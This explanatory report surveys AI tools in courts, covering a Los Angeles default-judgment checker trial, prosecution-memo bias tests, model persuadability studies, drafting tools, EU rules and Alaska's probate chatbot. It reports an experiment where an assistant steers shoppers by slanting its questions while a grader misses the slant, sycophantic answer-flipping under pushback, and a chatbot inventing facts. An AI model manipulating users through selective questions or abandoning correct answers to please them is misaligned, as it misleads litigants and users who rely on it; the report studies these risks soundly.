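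One extra catch is very little evidence. The assistant helped debtors more when the creditor had asked for too much. Students spotted 17 of 18 such errors with it and 11 without it. The trial therefore gives good reason to think that the assistant reduces false alarms and some excessive awards, but much weaker reason to think that it prevents judgments the court should never enter, which would matter most to someone with an expired debt.

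Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without the assistant had judged correctly. This happened in only a few cases per requirement, and the assistant's correct recommendations more than made up for it. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone, although these differences were not statistically significant.

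The researchers also tested for racial and gender bias by changing the defendants' names in 155 files. The assistant's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. It mostly finds dates, amounts and signatures, which probably leaves less room for bias than deciding who deserves to win.

A single session cannot show how an attorney would use the assistant after several months. If it is nearly always right, people may stop opening the citations. The students were also new to the work, while court staff may have handled hundreds of cases. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court, which should provide better evidence on both points.

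Even without AI, the students caught eight of 11 defects that called for refusal, in cases where the court had granted every request. They had up to ten minutes per case instead of an average of four. They also had a checklist that is not part of the court's standard procedure, though a court could adopt it without buying any software. The students may also have been more suspicious because they knew they were in a study.

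### Using the saved time

The court could use the assistant to review requests faster or more carefully. The table below applies the 25.9% time saving to the four minutes the court's attorneys now spend on a request, and to the 14.1 minutes the students who audited the granted judgments spent on a file. It is only an illustration, because the trial did not test the assistant at either pace.

| Type of review | Minutes per request | Hours a year for 30,000 requests |
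|---|---|---|
| Present review | 4.0 | 2,000 |
| Present review, 25.9% faster | 3.0 | about 1,480 |
| Careful review | 14.1 | 7,050 |
| Careful review, 25.9% faster | 10.4 | about 5,220 |

If the court kept its present standard, the assistant would save about 520 hours a year. If the court wanted every file reviewed as carefully as in the audit, the assistant would save over 1,800 hours compared with unaided review, but the court would still need about 2.6 times its present effort. No plausible saving of this size would let the court review every file thoroughly and also reduce its workload.

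As a middle course, the court could have somebody use the assistant to check every request against all seven requirements. The trial's timings imply that students spent about 5.8 minutes per case on these requirements without the assistant and 4.3 minutes with it. At 4.3 minutes each, 30,000 requests would take about 2,140 hours, only slightly more than now. Alternatively, the court could keep the faster version of its present review and spend the 520 hours saved on full 14.1-minute reviews of about 2,200 requests, chosen at random or because the assistant had flagged them.

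These calculations assume that the assistant saves the same percentage of time on quick and careful work, which may be wrong. An attorney with four minutes per file may already be skipping the searches that the assistant speeds up, and so have less time to save. Trained staff might also need less than 14.1 minutes for a careful review.

A court that looked only at its clearance rate would probably use the 520 hours to close more cases. But according to Worledge and colleagues, several Los Angeles judges were already considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, even though it would mean more manual review.

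However, the assistant could make the court's requirements harder to change later, because a judge who wants to add one would need somebody to change the software. The researchers designed the assistant so that each requirement can be edited separately, but they accept that this only reduces the problem.

### Memos that favour prosecution

The Los Angeles assistant answers narrow questions about documents. A tool that recommends what to do with a case has more room to favour one side, even without being told to. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo write more than 140,000 memos on whether to prosecute suspects.

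The researchers started with 20 real police reports from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City about shoplifting and drug offences. They made 30 versions of each report, half with names common among Black men and half with names common among white men. They also wrote a second version of each report with a legal flaw, such as an unlawful search or a mistaken identification. The model received every version 30 times under each of four prompts, which were either short or detailed and came from either a prosecutor or a defence lawyer.

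With each memo, the model gave a score for how strongly it favoured charges. The detailed prompts used a scale of 0 to 100, where a score above 50 meant that the prosecutor should file charges. The suspect's race made no significant difference. The average score was above 50 in almost every condition, whichever side had asked, and typically above 70 for the original reports. A case about $13 of shoplifted goods averaged 70.9, although many prosecutors would now drop such a case or send the person to a diversion programme, which avoids a normal prosecution.

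With the detailed prompts, asking as a prosecutor instead of a defence lawyer raised the score by only 6.6 points. Minor and moderate legal flaws lowered the defence lawyer's score by about four to six points. A severe flaw lowered it by 35 points, which turned the average recommendation against prosecution.

In one report, police stopped a man only because he was handing out flyers on a public pavement, then found a small amount of crack cocaine on him. A lawyer should see at once that the search was probably unlawful and that a court might exclude the drugs as evidence. The model recommended prosecution, citing the "seriousness of the offense". Even memos that mentioned a legal problem recommended prosecution 36% of the time.

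The high scores from the defence prompts may be realistic predictions rather than a sign of bias, because those prompts asked what the defence should expect the prosecutor to do. Pulvino and colleagues did not ask human prosecutors to score the same reports, so we don't know whether a score of 70 is harsher than an ordinary prosecutor's office would give. The flawed reports are better evidence, since a competent lawyer on either side should notice an unlawful search.

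Pulvino and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now several generations old, and no newer model. They expect newer models to have their own biases, which is a reason to test those models but does not show that the models favour prosecution.

A more recent model has done well on a related task. In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi fine-tuned (further trained) several language models on 41,332 police stops that lawyers had already classified. The best model, a version of GPT-4.1, identified illegal stops with over 90% accuracy. Its accuracy was 95% on the 85% of cases where it was most confident. These figures imply that it was right in only about 60% to 70% of the remaining cases, so a lawyer would still need to read those.

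Abrams and Choi's model was trained only to look for illegal stops. A model that can do this might still fail to mention an illegal stop when a prosecutor asks it for a charging memo. To test its own tool, an office could copy the most useful part of Pulvino and colleagues' method by inserting legal flaws into old reports and counting how many the tool mentions without a hint.

### Arguments that sway a model

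Judges are supposed to change their minds when they hear a good argument, but not to favour whichever party can afford the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how language models deciding cases handle this. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so no answer was obviously correct.

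Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Another 20 model set-ups then acted as judges, each reading the facts and one argument per side. Because the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, each advocate should have won about half the time if the quality of the writing and reasoning made no difference. Their measure of persuadability for a pair of advocates is:

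p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won, and n is the number they argued against each other. The measure, p₂, is the stronger advocate's lead over an even split. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100 and the other wins 25, p₂ is 50/200, or 0.25, a lead of 25 percentage points. It ranges from zero, when both advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins.

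Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on which model was judging. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time. The second range is probably more relevant to a person without a lawyer who faces a debt buyer's attorney.

Some of this effect may be desirable, since a better advocate may raise a legal point that the judge would otherwise have missed. To test whether legal content mattered, Suttle and Lillis had two advocate models each argue against a copy of itself, with one copy given a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, so legal content made some difference, but the margin was usually small.

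The model judges' rankings also seemed to depend on something that lawyers did not reward. Two law graduates compared pairs of arguments and chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates and the model judges ranked GPT-5.1 highest. The model judges also consistently ranked GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so human opinion is not a very reliable standard here either.

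Reversing the order of the arguments, which has no legal significance, also changed the result in 11% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% to 18% for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 58% for the least capable set-up, a small GPT-5 model with minimal reasoning. Deciding by coin flip would change the result in 50% of cases. A court could run each case in both orders and treat a changed result as a sign that the model does not reliably favour either side.

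A default judgment is a harder test of a model because only one side has made an argument. In a further experiment, the models first decided each case from the facts alone and were then given an argument for the opposite result. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer in 7% to 11% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 17% to 19%, but most of the smaller models changed theirs in 70% or more. Some of these smaller models had seemed hard to persuade when given both sides' arguments. Suttle and Lillis think these models could not tell which argument was better, so neither advocate gained much of an advantage.

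Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% to 18% of cases in this experiment, and in 55% to 66% when the conversation also contained its earlier answer followed by a message arguing against that answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. A clerk who disagreed with such a model could therefore persuade it to change a correct answer.

The study does not show how often human judges would have changed their minds, so the models may be no worse than people. It also covers only difficult appeals, and developers have since released newer models. But it gives a court some reason to have its file checker determine whether a particular document is present, as the Los Angeles assistant does, instead of which side should win. The answer to the narrower question depends less on how well the creditor's lawyer writes.

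### Steering by choice of question

A tool that talks to litigants can influence them through its choice of questions, without making any argument. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with a simulated shopping assistant. Each simulated shopper had fixed preferences and answered one question honestly. A separate AI model then recommended one of two products based on the answer and the product details, but had no information about which product was sponsored.

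For example, suppose two pairs of headphones have the same battery life, but one is more comfortable and the other is better on the feature the shopper cares about most. If the assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, the shopper truthfully says comfort, and the recommender picks the more comfortable pair. The shopper never gets a chance to mention the feature they care about most.

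Li compared three versions of the assistant across 40 cases. When Li gave the assistant a neutral instruction to ask about a useful difference between the products, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. That rate did not change when Li told the assistant to stay helpful but mentioned that the platform would benefit from one product. It rose to 70% when Li told the assistant to leave out the rival product's main strength. Compared with neutral questions, these slanted questions left the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

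A review of the final recommendations would probably have missed the problem. Li had another AI model grade 20 of the conversations with slanted questions, and it rated every recommendation as consistent with what the shopper had said. It detected the slant in all 20 only when it graded whether the question had covered the important differences.

The experiment involved no real people or courts, and the harm appeared only when Li explicitly asked for it. It is still a useful warning, because a court's chatbot also has to decide what to ask. It might ask a debtor whether they would prefer to pay at once or in instalments, but not when they last made a payment or whether they recognise the debt. Everything it then said about payment plans could be accurate, and the debtor might never learn that the claim had expired. Anyone who audits such a chatbot should read its questions as well as its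 answers.

Li's result for the mild instruction suggests that a chatbot whose instructions only mention the backlog might not steer people away from hearings, although 40 simulated purchases are weak evidence.

### How judges respond to algorithmic advice

A biased or easily swayed tool does less harm if judges examine its advice critically. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this research in *Man and Machine* and concluded that the scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions.

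The best evidence from controlled tests is the first randomised trial of a risk score in a real court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the score's recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but they would probably have made many of the same decisions without it. The rates of wrongly predicted reoffending did not differ significantly between these cases and those in which judges had no score.

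Laboratory studies found that an algorithm's advice had small effects. In one, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm alone. A review of 22 studies of real courts found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after courts introduced risk scores, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

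The effects could in theory be much larger. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation in which an algorithm, instead of judges, decided which defendants to release before trial. The algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Judges had released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, and released high-risk defendants when that charge was minor.

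Real courts have not come close to these gains, partly because judges often override the advice, sometimes rightly. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of details it did not have, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse and were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor guide to whether they would cause trouble before trial. In Virginia, where judges received risk scores at sentencing, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences when judges departed from the advice.

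Researchers cite the Virginia research on both sides of the argument about automation bias. Pulvino and colleagues cite it as evidence that even trained professionals tend to accept an algorithm's suggestions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite it as evidence against the claim that judges rely too much on algorithms, because the judges often overrode the scores and the scores' influence declined over time. Both readings can be right if the scores changed some sentences but judges didn't follow them automatically. But the evidence does not support the fear that judges will simply follow risk scores.

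Judges may not treat a language model's work the same way as a risk score. A judge can compare a score, which is a single number, with an opinion formed from the file and the hearing. Tools that check files or draft rulings, which some courts already use, do part of the reading and reasoning for the judge. A judge who has not read the underlying papers has less basis for disagreeing with the output. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not cover tools that write documents, and the randomised trial provides little evidence about them.

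Workload probably matters as well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note earlier findings that it affects how people respond to automated advice. The law students in the Los Angeles trial accepted some of the assistant's mistakes even though they could take up to ten minutes per case. An attorney with four minutes, or about three if the court cuts that time by the 25.9% saved, would have less opportunity to catch them.

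A court could test whether deadlines weaken its staff's checks on an AI assistant by inserting a known error into 200 of the assistant's reports over a year and counting how many the staff corrected. Half of the errors would go into reports in quiet weeks and half into reports just before a deadline, and a second person would check all 200 files before any judgment. If staff caught 90 of the 100 errors in quiet weeks but only 60 of the 100 before deadlines, the court would have good evidence that deadlines were weakening the checks.

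## AI tools used by judges and court staff

Some courts now give judges and their staff AI tools that write research memos and draft rulings, a much broader job than checking a default judgment request against a list. The vendors and governments behind these tools mostly promise speed and have published little about errors. Litigants may never learn that the court used such a tool in their case.

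### Learned Hand in Los Angeles and Riverside

The Los Angeles court began testing a drafting tool called Learned Hand in February 2026, and Riverside County's court signed an agreement for it the same month. The tool drafts orders and research memos using language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). It can also summarize hundreds of pages of filings and draw on samples of a judge's writing, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026).

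Los Angeles has the larger contract, worth about $314,000. Six judges and their staff research attorneys use the tool mainly for research, summarising motions and help with tentative rulings. California judges often give the parties these provisional decisions before a hearing so that the parties know which points to argue. Riverside's agreement is worth $10,000, and seven attorneys who work on civil and probate cases use the tool mostly for research memos. The Riverside court's chief executive officer, Jason Galkin, told CalMatters that the attorneys do not use it to draft tentative rulings.

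Shlomo Klapper, the company's founder and a former clerk at a federal appeals court, argues that judges need such tools to reduce their backlogs. He expects courts' workload to grow too fast for hiring to keep up, and wants every judge and staff attorney to have an AI clerk. He accepts that the tool may be biased, but says a court can test it for bias, which is hard to do with a person.

Klapper is right that software is easier to test than a judge. A court can run the same motion through the tool twice with only a party's name changed, as the researchers did with the default judgment assistant, but a judge cannot forget a case and decide it again. Klapper's argument still depends on someone running such tests and showing the results. The company had published none by May 2026, and neither court appears to have published an evaluation since. Any results would also go out of date, because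 the tool relies on models from three other companies, which keep replacing them.

The Los Angeles court chose to judge the tool by the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing, and it reviews the tool against them every quarter. These standards are sensible, and none of them concerns speed. But the court would not tell CalMatters in detail what would justify using the tool in criminal and family cases, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tool has met the court's requirements. The Riverside court is asking whether the tool helps its staff. Galkin said the court had set no criteria for expanding the tool's use because it did not yet know whether expansion was likely.

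Judges had little say in the Los Angeles contract. Samantha Jessner, the judge who chairs the Judicial Technology Advisory Committee, had only recently learned that the tool might be used beyond civil cases. She said ethical limits keep judges out of contract negotiations. Administrators can therefore agree to a tool's uses before the judges responsible for the rulings know about them.

A good way to test a tool that drafts rulings is to run it on motions that judges have already decided. Suppose it drafts rulings on 200 old motions, and 30 drafts reach a different outcome from the judge's. An experienced lawyer could read both rulings on each of those 30 motions, without knowing which was the judge's, and say which was better reasoned. This would reveal some of the tool's mistakes and some of the judges'. It would not show whether judges catch the tool's mistakes in daily use, since nobody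 would be relying on the drafts.

### Criminal motions and claims of racial bias

The Los Angeles contract allows the court to use the tool for two kinds of criminal motion. A motion to suppress asks the judge to exclude evidence, often because the police obtained it unlawfully. In a motion for post-conviction relief, a convicted person asks a court to reconsider their conviction or sentence.

Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, told CalMatters that these motions were the "greatest concern". A mistake could wrongly send somebody to prison or let off somebody who should have been convicted. Hochman would rather keep AI to routine, repetitive tasks. His office opposes many of the people who file such motions, so the concern exists on both sides.

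Some judges also objected to the tool's possible use on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, a 2020 law that lets people challenge a conviction or sentence they believe was affected by racial bias. At a lunch for judges in March, the two judges who lead the court's criminal branch said the tool could help with these petitions. One judge who was there said it could produce tentative decisions on whether to deny a petition or let it go forward, and feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". A second judge would not trust the tool even to summarise such a petition. Elizabeth Lashley-Haynes, a deputy public defender who specialises in these cases, said they depend on words with racial undertones that AI could not understand.

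The prediction about what AI can understand may be wrong, and the court could test it on old petitions. The worry about the first draft is harder to answer because people file the petitions from prison, and the court appoints a lawyer only if it finds that a petition has merit. A mistaken denial could therefore end a claim before any lawyer had worked on it.

If a judge mistakenly lets a weak petition go forward, the court has to read briefs and perhaps hold a hearing, and somebody will probably notice the weakness. Mistakenly denying a strong petition saves the court that time, and the mistake may never come to light. A court that measured the tool by how quickly it dealt with petitions would count these mistaken denials as successes.

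The court's executive officer, David Slayton, and Klapper both denied plans to use the tool for these petitions. A court spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits this use, but said the possibility "has not commenced in any way". Klapper said the company would first have to test for bias and develop that part of the tool with the court. In earlier emails to Riverside, however, Klapper had asked for a list of the motions "that generate the most pain" and gave the Racial Justice Act as an example.

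For criminal cases, Riverside's officials suggested starting with those that had "the largest paper records", and mentioned parole revocations and petitions from prisoners challenging a death sentence. A tool probably saves the most reading in such cases, but few mistakes could matter more than leaving something out of a summary in a death penalty case.

### What litigants in California can find out

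California's Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, requires each court to adopt a policy on generative AI before using the technology. Most superior courts now have one, according to CalMatters, which obtained the policies through public records requests. About a dozen of the 51 courts that had replied said they used AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft.

The policies in Los Angeles and Riverside require disclosure only if generative AI wrote the entire document. A judge who rewrote one paragraph of a ten-page draft would not have to mention the tool. Since judges are supposed to check and correct the tool's output, the disclosure requirement will rarely apply to a ruling that a judge has handled properly.

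One reasonable argument for such a narrow rule is that judges do not normally say which clerk wrote the first draft of a ruling, because the judge is responsible for it either way. A party who thinks the ruling is wrong can challenge what it says.

A party who knew that the court had used an AI tool would have a better idea of what to check. Language models sometimes cite cases that do not exist, and their summaries can omit important facts. Judges do not always catch these errors. CalMatters notes that the U.S. Senate investigated federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey over AI-drafted decisions with serious factual mistakes. Disclosure would be most useful with a tentative ruling, because a party could still point out an error at the hearing without paying for an appeal.

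It is also unclear whether the Los Angeles court has used Learned Hand on live cases. A spokesperson said that the court tests it on motions that judges have already decided, separately from live cases, and is months or years away from adopting such a tool. But the contract allows testing on live cases, and Slayton described judges and attorneys using the tool to help draft tentative rulings. Both accounts could be true if those rulings are exercises based on old motions. Both courts refused to say whether plaintiffs know of any testing on their cases, so a litigant in Los Angeles has no good way to find out whether the tool was used on theirs.

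### AI assistants for the Crown Court

On 9 June 2026, the UK government announced plans for AI assistants to help reduce the Crown Court's backlog of over 80,000 cases (*AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*). The assistants would help legal professionals and staff with routine research and case analysis. Legal experts and AI developers would build them together and test them in "highly controlled environments" before any use in court. The technology was then "yet to be developed", according to New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026).

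Judges were already planning to use another tool to help with listing, which means deciding when the court will hear each case. It identifies cases that are ready for trial and groups similar hearings together. This could save time without making decisions less careful. If the court calls a case for trial and one side isn't ready, the courtroom may go unused that day. Judges in Senegal saved time in a similar way, by cutting hearings at which little happened.

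The effect on litigants depends on how the tool ranks the cases that are ready for trial. Suppose a court has ten free days, and the tool finds five two-day trials and one ten-day trial. A court that wanted to close as many cases as possible would hear the five short trials. If it did this every time, the victim and defendant in the long case could wait for years even though their case was ready. The judge could avoid this by giving priority to cases that have waited longest or to defendants who are in jail.

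Ministers have so far defined success by productivity, efficiency and how long victims wait. The announcement says that the listing tool will make the most of the resources of judges, prosecutors and courts. It does not mention defence lawyers' time or say whether defendants will learn that AI has helped to prepare or schedule their case. A tool that treated a case as ready once the prosecution was ready could leave the defence too little time.

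Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, said that "the pilot must be thoroughly evaluated", but no evaluation of the assistants appears to have been published by early December 2026. Senior judges remain fairly optimistic about AI in general. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the incoming Master of the Rolls, the senior judge responsible for civil justice, said AI had "potentially transformative implications for justice".

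### What British evaluations have measured

Other British courts and tribunals already use AI. Judges in England and Wales have had access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat since April 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review for the Nuffield Foundation. In September 2025, a tax tribunal judge became the first in England and Wales to confirm in a reported decision that they had used it, to summarise the parties' documents. The parties learned of this because the judge chose to disclose it. Scotland's courts use AI for transcription and for extracting data from court papers, but say they are not considering it for judicial decisions.

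Sargeant found 45 AI tools in use or in development in civil, family and administrative justice in the UK. Only seven had any public evaluation. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reports that courts and tribunals had the most, with 12. No published study showed how these tools had changed how long cases take or the experience of the people in them.

The closest evidence was a 2020 report on a pilot in the business courts, where software helped lawyers sort through the documents each side had to show the other. Of the lawyers who responded, 85% said the pilot did not save costs, and about 71% thought it increased the burden on the courts. Lawyers chose whether to respond, and the report did not assess the software separately from the rest of the pilot. This is therefore weak evidence about AI, but it shows that a court cannot assume that software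 will save time.

The Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has reported clearer savings. Officials who received an AI summary of an asylum interview reviewed the transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster than officials without one. Another tool, which searches policy documents, saved an average of 37 minutes per case. The officials reported these figures themselves. Some said they saved less time when a summary did not show where in the transcript a statement came from.

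Saving time on single tasks does not always make an organisation more productive. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade reported that Copilot saved them an average of 1.3 hours when drafting a document, but scheduling took 0.6 hours longer with it. The department found no evidence that the savings raised its overall productivity. Hertfordshire police tried using AI to write witness statements and saved no time, because officers had to correct made-up details and poor storytelling.

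In social care, some managers responded to AI transcription by expecting longer and more detailed assessments, which used up the time social workers had saved. The same result would be a failure for a court trying to clear a backlog, but a litigant might well prefer it if the extra detail was accurate and somebody read it.

Two gaps in this research matter particularly for litigants. British guidance relies on human oversight as the main safeguard, yet Sargeant found no evaluation of a British tool that tested whether this oversight works. Researchers have also mostly studied one tool at a time, which can miss errors that pass from one tool to the next. If a witness says "I didn't sign it" and the transcription tool leaves out "didn't", a second tool could summarise the transcript accurately and a third could draft a ruling that follows from the summary. Both would pass a test of their own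 work, but the ruling would still be wrong.

Sargeant's review did not cover criminal cases. Researchers at Northumbria University have mapped the use of AI across criminal justice in England and Wales, and they also recommend independent national evaluation of the tools.

### Brazil and China

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, sets national goals for them each year. The first goal is to decide more cases than parties file, a clearance rate above 100%. In December 2024, the Supreme Federal Court introduced MARIA, a generative AI tool that drafts case summaries and reports for its judges.

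In the courts the Council oversees, its Resolution 615 of 2025 lets judges decide whether to mention in a ruling that generative AI helped write it, but requires the court's internal system to record the use automatically. Litigants may therefore never learn that AI was used, but an auditor with access to the records could compare how often higher courts overturn rulings written with and without it. The comparison would have to account for the kinds of cases in which judges choose to use AI. Los Angeles could make the same comparison only if its court kept similar records.

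Chinese courts also judge their performance partly by how many cases they close and how quickly. In 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that allows AI to assist judges but not to decide cases in their place. Under the opinion, users may decline AI help or stop using it at any time. This protects a judge who distrusts the tool and a litigant using a court's online service, but it seems to offer less to a litigant whose judge is happy to use AI.

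### High-risk tools under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those meant to help judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of these systems.

| What the tool does | High-risk? | The Commission's reasoning |
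|---|---|---|
| Drafts judgments or parts of them | Yes | It helps the judge interpret the facts and apply the law |
| Drafts small-claims decisions or uncontested payment orders | Yes | It is close to the decision and affects it |
| Suggests how precedents apply to a case | Yes | This is part of a judge's central task |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Usually exempt | It only prepares the work, unless it also recommends whether to admit the claim |
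| Checks a judge's finished draft for facts it has not addressed | Usually exempt | It improves work the judge has already done |
| Searches evidence or arranges it by date | No | It organises the evidence without evaluating it |
| Transcribes hearings | No | It is a technical aid |
| Assigns cases to judges | No | It is administrative |
| Answers the public's questions about procedure | No | It does not assist the judge |

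By these examples, a European court that used Learned Hand to draft rulings would be using a high-risk system. The default judgment assistant would probably also count, since it recommends whether a request satisfies each legal requirement, though a version that only found and highlighted the relevant passages might not. The Commission applies the same rules to uncontested cases, which benefits people who never respond to a lawsuit.

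The treatment of listing tools is less clear. A tool that schedules cases by length and judges' holidays resembles the Commission's example of case assignment, while one that reads the file and decides whether the evidence is complete is making more of a legal assessment. But scheduling can affect a defendant in jail as much as many rulings do, so the distinction between administration and judging does not always reflect how much a decision affects the litigant.

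Public chatbots that provide information about procedure fall outside the Act's high-risk category, although the Act separately requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. They can still influence a case through the questions they ask and what they leave out.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a court that uses a high-risk system to assign people with the training and authority to oversee it, to monitor how it works, and normally to keep its logs for at least six months. The court must also tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. This duty is much broader than the one in Los Angeles, because it applies even if the judge rewrites most of the draft. The article does not specify how detailed the notice must be, so a summons that says only that the court uses AI might be enough, even though that would not help anyone find a mistake.

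These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records the Council's final approval of the change on 29 June 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the new date for the duty to inform people.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Courts presumably count as public authorities for this purpose, so a drafting tool that a court installs in November 2027 could run for more than two and a half years before the court has to tell litigants about it, though the court could tell them sooner.

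National authorities will do most of the enforcement. The European Union has made its AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems whose provider also built the underlying model, but it excluded systems for the administration of justice. This makes some sense because courts differ from country to country and have good reason to guard their independence, but protection for litigants could also vary.

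The Commission's guidance on which systems are high-risk may also change. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission presented the guidance as a draft in May 2026, with no timetable for adoption, and it will not be binding even when finished. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

### Stalled rules in the US federal courts

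The U.S. federal judiciary has been trying to write rules for AI, but by November 2026 officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Critics worried about the burden on lawyers, and the rule-makers struggled to define AI. The technology also changes much faster than the rules can.

A rule on what judges must disclose could avoid some of these problems. It would put little burden on lawyers, and it would not need a perfect definition of AI if it covered any software that wrote part of a ruling or summarised the evidence for the judge. A federal rule would not bind the Los Angeles court, because state courts follow their own procedure.

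In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Martin (2026) proposes that the judiciary run its own secure environment for testing leading AI models. Judges could then compare models without relying on vendors' claims. If they measured only how quickly a model summarised a motion, they would learn little about its effect on litigants. They could also count how often it missed a fact that would have changed the ruling, and publish the figure so that lawyers and litigants would know how far to trust the model.

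## AI tools for people without lawyers, legal aid and public defenders

Some courts also offer AI tools to litigants. A court's chatbot can explain how a case works, but the court has to stay neutral, so the chatbot cannot tell one side how to win. Legal-aid organisations and public defenders can take a client's side, but they have too few lawyers for everyone who needs one. Many people therefore ask ChatGPT or a similar general-purpose system for help, and American federal judges are now reading filings prepared with that help.

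### Alaska's probate chatbot

In January 2026, Alaska's courts released the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), according to Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026). AVA is a chatbot about probate, the court process for distributing a dead person's property. The courts planned to build it in three months but took well over a year, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026).

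Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, wanted a low-cost version of its family law helpline, whose staff give people free guidance. She usually releases new software imperfect and improves it later, but she held AVA to a higher standard because someone who acted on a wrong answer could harm their family or the estate.

According to Thomson Reuters, AVA retrieves relevant passages from the court's own material, and a language model then writes an answer from them. Early versions still made things up. When the team asked where to get legal help, the chatbot suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, but the state has none. Aubrie Souza, the National Center for State Courts consultant who co-wrote *Court Chatbots*, said the team had trouble with invented answers whichever model it used.

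AVA leaves more of the checking to its users than the Los Angeles file checker, which automatically discards quotations that are not in the file. Each AVA answer links to the court webpages it is based on, and the court tells people to read them.

The team wrote 91 test questions, such as which form to use to transfer a dead relative's car. Checking the answers took too much staff time, so the team cut the list to 16 (Court Leader's Advantage gives 15). These included questions AVA had got wrong, complicated ones and some that people were likely to ask often. Usage fees were low. Tom Martin, whose company LawDroid built AVA, estimated that 20 queries cost about 11 cents under one set-up, so asking all 91 would cost about 50 cents.

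Marz said the project needed to be 100% accurate, and 16 questions are too few to show anything close to that. A chatbot that answered one in six random questions wrongly would get all 16 right about 5% of the time, since (5/6)^16 is about 0.05. It would almost never get 91 right. The team's questions were harder than random ones, so the test is better than this calculation suggests. But LawDroid had already used the original questions to improve AVA's answers, so AVA might do worse on new ones. The court will also need to repeat the test as OpenAI and other developers replace the models AVA depends on.

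User testing also changed AVA's tone. Early versions offered condolences, but testers wanted answers about probate and said they were tired of hearing that people were sorry for their loss, so the team removed most of the condolences.

By the launch, Marz had lowered the goal. Some of the chatbot's answers were wrong or incomplete, so she was no longer confident that a chatbot could do the work of the court's human facilitators, although she thought better models might change that.

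### What AVA will not do

The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* lists what AVA can explain, including the types of probate case, the duties of the person who manages the estate, and the forms people may need. AVA cannot give legal advice, tell people what to do in their case, predict what will happen, or review a will or a filled-in form.

Suppose a man leaves two wills. The older one divides his savings between his daughter and son, and the newer one gives everything to the son. AVA could explain the procedure to both children, but it could not tell the daughter whether to challenge the newer will or the son how to defend it. If it advised the daughter, the court would be helping to prepare a case that one of its judges might have to decide.

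Some of AVA's limits, however, come from its errors rather than the court's neutrality. The human facilitators work for the same neutral court, and Marz gave up on making AVA match them because it made mistakes. The National Center's guidance also allows court staff to help people correct draft papers. A more accurate chatbot could point out a missing signature to the daughter or the son without favouring either. Courts should be able to drop these restrictions as models improve, but a better model would not make it fair for the court to tell the daughter whether to sue.

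The court keeps transcripts of people's questions and AVA's answers, and may use them for an outside audit. The transcripts should help the court find mistakes, but they also mean that anything people tell AVA, they are telling the court that will decide their case. The court tells users to leave out personal and financial information, which protects them but also keeps AVA's answers general.

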